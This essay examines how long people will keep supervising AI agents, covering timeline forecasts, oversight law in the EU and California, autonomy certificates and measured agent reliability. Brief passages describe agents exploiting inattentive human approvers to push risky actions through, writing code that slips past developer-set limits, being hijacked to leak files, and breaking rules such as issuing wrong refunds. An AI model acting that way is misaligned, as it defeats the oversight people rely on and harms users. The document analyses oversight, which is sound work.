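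Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May, according to *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. By October he was describing a widening gap between users. He guessed that about 5,000 people have access to the strongest systems inside the laboratories, where agents do in weeks what might have taken leading experts years. But most professionals "still see only a modest uplift", he says in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. IlSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte* reports that he sees the clearest gains in work with defined goals and checkable results.

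He did not replace the ten-year estimate with a new one in any of these statements. The estimate was an average of his impressions of several obstacles, and agents overcame one of the largest, their uselessness for serious programming, within months. It would be odd if that did not change the average. But the obstacles that matter most for unattended work are rare failures and the inability to learn on the job, and in his 2026 remarks he did not claim similar progress on either.

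### Organisations, regulation and the cost of errors

Partial autonomy could last a long time even if agents keep getting better. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, but they expect it to spread at the speed of earlier technologies. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, people start to use the products, and organisations then change how they work. Progress in a laboratory speeds up only the early stages. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they redesigned the whole factory floor around electric power.

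Errors further slow the move to full autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the problem first. After a failure like that, hospitals and regulators want evidence from real use before they trust a system to work alone, and collecting it takes years. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect a growing share of jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

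In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework but said it holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously, but argued that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition matters because many of the people with short timelines think recursive self-improvement has begun.

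Karpathy also expects AI to spread slowly. He told Patel that he once looked for the effect of computers and smartphones in economic growth figures and couldn't find it because they had spread so gradually. He pictured AI in call centres, where the work is among the easiest to automate, handling 80% of calls and passing the rest to people, who would also supervise teams of five AIs. He expected some companies to cut staff and then rehire a year or two later.

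Recent adoption figures give this argument mixed support. The share of firms that reported using AI on an unchanged US Census Bureau question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). If the share kept rising at that rate, six percentage points a year, 80% of firms would be using AI in just under ten years. If it followed the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow, reaching 80% would take about seven. The question covers any use of AI, including uses far simpler than an agent.

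Large companies are moving much faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At that rate the share would reach 80% in about three years, whichever curve we use. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict roughly this, since companies can buy agents much faster than they can reorganise around them.

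Neither survey measures whether people check the agents' work. One company can run thousands of agents and have people approve every important step, while another leaves a single agent unsupervised on a dull task in an industry that otherwise uses no AI. So the figures measure how fast agents spread, which is only indirectly connected to how long people will supervise them. The diffusion argument is strongest for hospitals, banks and other places where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators must be satisfied. It is much weaker for AI companies that use their own agents to write their software, which is the case most of the short forecasts are about. Partial autonomy could plausibly end in those companies years before it ends in hospitals.

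### Physical work and tacit knowledge

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has a much longer timeline than Karpathy, but for a much harder endpoint. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, he and Cotra discuss "self-sufficient AI", which could keep its power plants running, mine quartz, make chips and go on growing its own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

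Lee bases this on years of reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's wheeled delivery robots, which carry lunch at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though he thinks they needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human maintenance and thin profit margins have held them back. Humanoid robots would face more difficulty, in his view, because no robot hand matches a human one, and a robot that needs repair every few days can't compete with a human body that works for decades and heals itself. After somebody has a prototype with all the necessary abilities, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to put hundreds of millions of affordable robots to work.

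Cotra replied that the robots' AI is probably a bigger bottleneck than their hardware. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, so better AI could make existing designs useful quite suddenly.

They also disagreed about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but never write down. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, it could take decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from having a particular problem. Cotra replied that automating those workers' jobs would be profitable, so companies would train AI systems to do them. She added that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and learn by trial and error. Lee wasn't sure automation would be that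 profitable, since he expected that factories had already automated most of the routine work and kept people mainly to deal with breakdowns.

Tacit knowledge is a problem for office agents too. A new AI agent at an insurance company won't know which clients always pay late or which rules the staff ignore. How long this holds agents back depends on whether they can learn on the job, as new employees do.

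Lee's other point that carries over to AI agents is that the cheapest arrangement is usually a specialised machine that does 95 to 99% of the work and a person who does the rest. The company then grows by adding more of both. Patel similarly speculated in his interview with Karpathy that as a job approaches 99% automation, the people who do the last 1% become a bottleneck, and their pay could rise and then collapse once that 1% is automated too. If so, partial autonomy could last for years at a very high level of automation and then end abruptly. But high pay for the last 1% is also a strong incentive to automate it, so this argument doesn't by itself support a long wait.

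Lee's 50-year median shouldn't count as a forecast for agents that work at a computer. He expects that an AI could make all of a society's high-level decisions, with people following its instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots can do all physical work cheaply. Cotra recalled him also saying that he wouldn't be surprised if the necessary cognitive abilities existed within ten years. Lee and Cotra are therefore closer on purely digital work than in their headline forecasts.

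### The slower forecasts and their endpoints

Other slow forecasts also have demanding endpoints. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict when an AI will pass fixed tests. For "weakly general AI", these include a conversation test, maths exam questions and an old video game. The harder question on the "first general AI system" also requires the AI to assemble a model car.

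AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines could do the same for every occupation. The most recent individual forecast is from Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who debated Kokotajlo in November. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040.

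| Forecaster | Endpoint | Median | Time from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 80% success on 8-hour tasks | 2028 | 1 to 2 years |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | weakly general AI | August 2028 | under 2 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 80% success on 8-hour tasks | 2030 | 3 to 4 years |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | first general AI system | October 2032 | about 6 years |
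| Karpathy (October 2025) | agents comparable to an employee or intern | about 2035 | about 9 years |
| Erdil (November 2026) | full automation | 2040 | 13 to 14 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 | about 20 years |
| AI Impacts (2023) | machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | about 20 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | about 23 years |
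| Lee | self-sufficient AI | in 50 years | about 50 years |
| AI Impacts (2023) | machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 | about 90 years |

AGI and the end of supervision could come at different times. An agent doesn't need to outperform the best tenth of lawyers to process invoices unsupervised, so supervision could end for many tasks well before 2050. It could also continue after AGI for legal reasons or by choice. The panel's forecasts for 8-hour tasks are more relevant to supervision, and they are two decades earlier than its forecasts for AGI. But they are for an 80% success rate, which is well short of what unattended work usually needs.

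The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving this century, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%, so the panel's forecast for AGI on this definition is even later than the 2050 date suggests.

AI Impacts' medians for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, although an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. The gap probably reflects how people respond to the wording more than what will happen. The survey is also old, and such forecasts can change quickly. Its median for tasks was 13 years earlier than the one in the previous survey, conducted only a year before.

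Erdil's forecast deserves more weight because he made it after seeing the results of 2026. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and make robots fold laundry at about human speed, but his median forecast for full automation is still more than a decade away. Patel attributes most of the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo to whether AI systems can rapidly speed up AI research without more computing power. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that this produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's forecast of a long wait is therefore tentative, since he sees a 20% chance of such a drastic change within about two years.

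The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That makes the 2030 date for 8-hour tasks look late, but it casts less doubt on the 2050 date, because most occupations are messier than benchmark tasks. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence for short timelines and found it less decisive than it first appears. He pointed out that models still struggle with complex real-world work. The best attempts to measure that weakness are still rather odd experiments, such as simulated vending machines and a real café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He counts the gap between AI performance on clean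 and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

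## The view that people should stay involved even when agents could work alone

Some people see partial autonomy as a permanent design. A bank may require two signatures on a large payment however capable its clerks are. Similarly, a better agent might do more between checks without removing the reason for them. In the forecasts so far, by contrast, people approve steps and check results because agents still make mistakes, so the arrangement should end once agents are good enough, whether that takes three years or thirty.

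### The argument against building fully autonomous agents

Four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, have made the most direct case for this view. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) sort AI systems into five levels by how much the model decides. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that developers have written, and at the third, it picks a tool and the inputs to give it. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code, and this is the only level at which the system alone is in control.

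Mitchell and colleagues then collected claims about the benefits and dangers of agents from research, company material, surveys and news reports. They grouped the claims under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and asked how each benefit or risk changes with the level of autonomy. More autonomous agents can help with more kinds of task, and save more time if they are accurate, but several harms grow as people give up control.

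Errors spread further as agents become more autonomous. At the lower levels of autonomy, an inaccurate model may pick the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent, that mistake affects later steps, and if the agent writes its own code, there is no fixed limit on what the mistake can affect. The risk to privacy also grows because agents need access to be useful, and one that can reach a user's phone calls and social media accounts could publish something intimate. Safety risks grow too, since steps that look harmless one at a time can do damage together. An agent that operates a computer the way its owner does can also delete files or spend money without triggering any alert.

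These harms can lead to one another. An outsider who hijacks an agent and has it send him confidential files can use them to ruin the user's reputation or finances and to find his next victims. Misplaced trust makes this worse, and it is more likely when a system is right most of the time.

Mitchell and colleagues oppose the top level of autonomy, where agents write and run their own code, because developers have more control below it. Developers who wrote all the code an agent can run can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code can cause a breach they didn't foresee or get around a limit they set. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in such agents and many foreseeable harms, so they conclude that nobody should build them. To show why human checks matter, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet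 missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the error.

They also respond to arguments that full autonomy might help scientists understand human intelligence or compensate for human error, and that it might come with AGI, which could help with climate change and hunger and bring large economic gains. They reply that if anyone builds AGI, people should still keep some control over it. But this assumes that most of the benefits would survive the restriction. By their own account, helpfulness and efficiency can both rise with autonomy, so it's hard to see why the last step to full autonomy would add no benefit. They also gathered claims about harms without measuring how often the harms occur.

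The line is hard to apply. Coding agents like those Karpathy uses write and run code all day, which puts them at the top level. Elsewhere Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and an agent confined to a sealed-off computer wouldn't meet that definition. The narrower definition makes more sense, but it is more about the agent's limits than a person's role in the task. An agent with three approved tools could process invoices for a year with nobody standing by and still fall below their line, despite having full task autonomy. Their argument therefore supports permanent limits on agents, and a person who can override those agents, better than it supports a permanent human role in every task.

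### Certificates for a maximum level of autonomy

Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, from the user as operator to the user as observer. They propose *autonomy certificates* to hold an agent at a chosen level however capable it becomes. Each certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment.

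Suppose a company wants a level 4 certificate for a bookkeeping agent that must get approval for every payment. The company writes an "autonomy case", which gives arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at level 4 and no higher. It sends the case to an outside certifier, with a private working copy of the agent to test. The certifier could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a business. It runs its own tests, then either issues the certificate or asks for a revised agent or a better case. The certificate goes in the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.

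If the company later gives the agent a tool that can alter a database, or moves it into different software, the certificate no longer holds and the company must apply again. Feng and colleagues would allow a quicker review for minor changes. Renewal could still be a heavy burden, since a company that adopted each new model might have to apply every few months.

The certificate also wouldn't show whether the person's approval reduces the risk. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a level 4 agent that can earn its own money after one click from its user is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no click. They still think careful development of level 5 agents may be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

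### Accountability, liability and consent

Institutions have other reasons to keep a person, and some of them would apply even to an agent that never failed.

One reason to keep people involved is that somebody has to answer for what the agent does. Zheng and colleagues make it a rule that an agent shouldn't operate with more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to be accountable for. But accountability doesn't require someone to watch every step. At their higher levels of autonomy, failures come more often from bad design or specification than from mistakes during the work, so the people responsible do most of their job before the agent starts.

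Liability gives a company a more selfish reason to keep a person involved. If a system covered by European AI law causes harm, it will matter how closely its overseer followed the developer's instructions, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. A company may therefore want a trained overseer on record even if the agent rarely fails. It may also want somebody to blame, and an overseer could serve that purpose even with no time or authority to stop the agent. That is a reason to check what the overseer can actually do.

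An agent can't gain consent just by becoming more capable. Only the user can give it permission to use her bank account. The same applies to people affected by a decision. California's new law on automated dismissals lets unions waive its protections, but only in a contract that says so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. Workers are therefore entitled to the human check, and their employer can't drop it just because the software has improved. Consent doesn't always keep a person involved, though, since a user can authorise a thousand payments in advance and never look at any of them.

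### What the laws require of the person

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps to decide who gets a loan. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

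- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A separate article obliges the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

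Nothing on the list requires the overseer to approve each decision. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a person who monitors the system and can stop it may sometimes be enough. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

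None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies probably can't avoid the high-risk category just by adding a person to the process, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a duty that comes with the category.

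California's law covers far fewer decisions but requires more of the person. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies on the system "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.

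National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer checks the employee's file and finds she is on protected leave. The employer then can't discipline or dismiss her based on that report.

When the employer goes ahead, it must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result. It must also name somebody she can contact and, if she asks, describe the data about her that the system used. But the statute doesn't define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out. An employer could claim that the software played only a secondary part and skip the corroboration, but it has to prove that claim if the case is contested.

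The law could affect many workplaces. In an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), 90% of American managers said their company had at least one tool for automated management. California has similar rules for some professions. It bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, and bars lawyers from handing their core work over entirely to AI, according to ITPro.

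### Competition and empty approvals

Without such rules, a company has good reason to drop human checks as agents improve. Suppose checking a task costs \$20 and always catches an error that would cost \$1,000. Checking saves money as long as the agent errs more than once in 50 tasks. If the agent errs once in 500, the company spends \$10,000 on checks to avoid a \$1,000 loss, and a rival that stops checking can charge less. If an error would cost \$100,000, checking is worthwhile until errors are rarer than one in 5,000. Competition is therefore likely to remove people first from work where errors are cheap and reversible.

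People can also make the result worse. Feng and colleagues concede that when the information is too complex for the user to follow, she may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. A company that insisted on her involvement would then be paying for her time and getting more errors.

Supporters of human involvement can reply that companies don't bear all the harm their errors cause. A wrongful dismissal hurts the worker more than the employer, so an employer that counts only its own losses will stop checking too early. A law can correct this by making every employer it covers pay for the check, so that none gains by dropping it. But the law has to make evasion expensive. California's civil penalty is \$500 per violation. If corroborating a dismissal takes \$60 of a manager's time, skipping it saves money whenever the chance of a penalty is below 12%, although a court could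 add punitive damages and legal fees.

Competition between places is harder to deal with. In 2025, California's legislature passed a broader bill, by 28 votes to 9 in the Senate and 45 to 17 in the Assembly. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. The chamber was also campaigning against AI rules that it said could make the state less competitive, but its complaint about the bill's cost was about independent contractors, not the human check. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom vetoed the bill as "overly broad".

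The version he signed a year later leaves out contractors, hiring and promotion, and requires notice only after a system has been used, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Yet both versions required a person to review dismissals. European lawmakers also talked about competitiveness when they postponed the AI Act's duties, but they kept the duty of oversight. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Both places kept a requirement for human involvement despite political pressure, though with a smaller scope or a later start.

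A human check required by law can still become a formality. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", and about agents that might exploit a bored approver to get risky actions through. People who rarely have to step in also tend to lose skill and attention. The laws only partly guard against this. The European overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but someone aware of the bias can still give in to it. The Californian reviewer has to look for support for the decision, but may look only at the data that the software used. In the timecard example, the timecards would confirm that the employee was absent, but only her personnel file shows why. A reviewer without independent evidence can do little more than agree, whereas the people who caught the false missile alarm had other warning systems to compare.

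One answer is to require fewer approvals so that people can consider each one carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that nobody can approve every action in a long run. It recommends human decisions at fixed points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems in between. Approval requirements can loosen as an agent proves reliable. This is a sensible way to avoid approvals given without thought, but it gives up part of the claim that people should stay involved even when agents could work alone. If agents that prove reliable no longer need approval, partial autonomy is a temporary stage, at least where approval serves only to catch mistakes. It could still be permanent where people want a say in the decision for its own sake.

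Even someone who thinks people should stay involved may doubt that they will. The spread of agents that write and run their own code shows that companies won't hold back just because researchers advise it, though it doesn't show that Mitchell and colleagues were wrong about the risks. As a prediction rather than a recommendation, the view is most convincing for decisions that a law names, such as dismissals in California. A person could remain involved in those decisions long after agents could make them alone, much as regulators still require pilots in airliners that can largely fly themselves. The view is least convincing for software and AI research, where the short forecasts are concentrated. Kokotajlo's August median for an automated coder was November 2027, a month before the first European oversight duties begin, and those duties don't cover software engineering.

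## How reliable an agent must be to work unattended

An agent can be very good at each step of a task and still fail at the whole task most of the time. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and one uncorrected mistake at any of them ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed at the task only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). At 99.9% per step it succeeds about 90% of the time, and it needs 99.99% per step to succeed 99% of the time.

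Most forecasts of a short period of partial autonomy start from METR's 50% time horizon, but few people would leave an agent unattended on tasks it fails half the time. To estimate when they could, we have to convert the 50% horizon into a horizon at 99% or higher. There is very little data at those success rates, so the conversion depends on an assumption about how agents fail.

### How the risk of failure changes during a task

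The simplest assumption comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate is the chance that the agent fails at a given point in a task, given that it has not failed so far. Points in a task are measured in human working time, so the agent runs the same risk in what would be a person's first minute of work as in the last. Then

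$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $h$ is the 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, with $h$ as their half-life.

This explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The same reasoning gives the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, the 99% horizon a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon a seven-hundredth. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, and the horizon must double a little over three times to make up for that. This is consistent with Karpathy's claim that every nine takes about the same amount of work.

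The model fitted METR's data on agents about as well as METR's own curve did, but it didn't fit the data on people. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded at about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. (Ord gives 6.25% instead of 0.4%, but that is the result of four halvings, and 12 hours is eight times an hour and a half, so the success rate should halve eight times.)

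In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard rate change, known as the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = \exp\!\left(-(t/\lambda)^{k}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ stretches the whole curve, and a better agent has a larger $\lambda$. The shape parameter $k$ determines how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant when $k = 1$, as in the earlier model. It rises when $k$ is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls when $k$ is below 1. At $k = 0.6$, the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the agent's progress through the task doubles.

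Hamilton found $k$ significantly below 1 for every model. He estimates it at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord says the significance of the result convinced him that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. A better fit alone would not have been conclusive, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one. Ord takes the agents' values to cluster around 0.6.

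Newer models have a much larger $\lambda$, but $k$ has hardly changed. Agents have therefore become less likely to fail at every point in a task, but their risk of failure still doesn't fall as steeply over the task as it does for people. Hamilton suspects that people are better at correcting their errors. If agents were quickly learning to recover from mistakes, as Greenblatt expects, $k$ should be falling, but there was no sign of that up to Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates for single models are noisy, though. Ord had been quite sure that Opus 4.5 would have a more human $k$, because it was outstanding at 50% and only average at 80%. Its $k$ was similar to the other models', and he couldn't explain why.

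The average hazard rate can also fall without the agent recovering from mistakes, if the risk is constant within each task but some tasks are much riskier than others. The risky tasks produce most of the early failures, so the attempts still running later are mostly at safe tasks. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and it fits METR's uneven results for GPT-5 on tasks of similar length. If this is the explanation, the average curve underestimates the agent's reliability on some tasks and overestimates it on others. A company that knew which tasks its agent always completes could let it work on them unattended today.

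### From 16 hours at 50% to eight hours at 99%

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, METR's lower bound in May 2026 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. For a success rate $q$, both models give the horizon

$$t_q = h\left(\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}$$

At 99% reliability, the fraction in brackets is 0.0145. With $k = 1$, the agent's 99% horizon is 1.45% of 16 hours, or about 14 minutes. With $k = 0.6$, it is about 50 seconds. Before the agent could be left alone with a full day's work at 99% reliability, its horizons would have to grow 34-fold if $k = 1$ and 580-fold if $k = 0.6$.

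| $k$ | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Doublings until the 99% horizon is 8 hours | Wait at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 5.1 | 20 months |
| 0.9 | 4.5 hours | 9 minutes | 5.8 | 23 months |
| 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 9.2 | 37 months |

Counting from May 2026, the waits end between January 2028 and June 2029 if horizons keep doubling every four months at all success rates and $k$ stays the same. These dates also depend on the work resembling METR's tasks, which a program can score and which involve no other agents and few limits on resources.

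METR's 80% horizons help to narrow the range, although they aren't independent of the 50% horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of METR's paper on time horizons, reports 80% horizons about a fifth as long as the 50% ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59, a ratio of about one to four. These ratios correspond to a $k$ of about 0.7 and 0.83, respectively. The agent in the example would then have a 99% horizon of between two and six minutes, and the wait would be 26 to 31 months.

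The same paper found that 80% and 50% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 and 212 days, as we would expect if better models have proportionally lower hazard rates throughout a task. But Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly, which is evidence against this. If unattended work follows that pattern, all the waits above are too short.

The wait also depends on the choice of curve. The main alternative to the Weibull curve is METR's log-logistic curve. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve was the better fit for seven models. The two are nearly identical between 20% and 80% success but differ by a factor of ten or more at the highest success rates. Ord reports that the log-logistic fit gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull one. For $k = 0.6$ in the example, that lengthens the horizon from 50 seconds to about 17 minutes and shortens the wait from 37 months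 to 19. But the factor depends heavily on how the curves are fitted. If both have to pass through the same 50% and 80% horizons, the log-logistic 99% horizon is only about twice as long, and the wait is 32 months.

Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain. Applying the curve to people gives another reason to doubt its estimates for very short tasks. With $k = 0.37$ and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, a person's 99% horizon would be less than a tenth of a second. Skilled people obviously complete many longer tasks with 99% reliability, so either the curve is wrong for very short tasks or the average combines tasks that should be treated separately. Either problem may also affect the agents' 50-second estimate.

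Even so, the 99% horizon lags far behind the 50% horizon in all of these calculations. With both horizons doubling every four months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about two years after the 50% horizon if $k = 1$, and almost three and a half years after it if $k = 0.6$. Forecasts based only on the 50% horizon leave out this delay.

### Reliability measured directly

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton, measures reliability instead of extrapolating it. The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench's airline tasks, simulated customers ask the agent for refunds and booking changes. The group used only 26 of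 the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

Their protocol has agents attempt each task five times under identical conditions. The agents then face reworded instructions, reformatted data, and tools that fail with a probability of 20%. After a task, the agent rates its own confidence from 0 to 100. The group borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

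- *consistency*: whether repeated runs end the same way, with similar steps and costs;
- *robustness*: whether the agent copes with faults, format changes and rewording;
- *predictability*: whether its confidence shows when it is likely to fail;
- *safety*: how often it breaks rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, and how much harm that could do.

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well they suit unattended work. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks, while another has a 60% chance of solving any given task. The first will solve 60% of the tasks in all five of five runs, but the second will solve only about 8% of them that consistently. An employer could give the first agent only the tasks it reliably solves, but the second has no such tasks.

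Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Across the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, average accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The individual dimensions of reliability changed very differently. The table compares Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, with GPT-5.5 and one of the two versions of GPT-5.2 that the group tested. The τ-bench figures are from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the GAIA figures are from Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*.

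| | Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Runs with no rule broken | 36% | 95% | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

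Calibration improved most. The score is one minus the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate. Haiku's confidence was off by 67 percentage points on τ-bench, and GPT-5.5's by 11. Safety also improved greatly. Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs and GPT-5.5 in 6%, although GPT-5.2 had already reached that rate. The most common violation across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, so 6% is still high for an airline that lets an agent issue refunds by itself.

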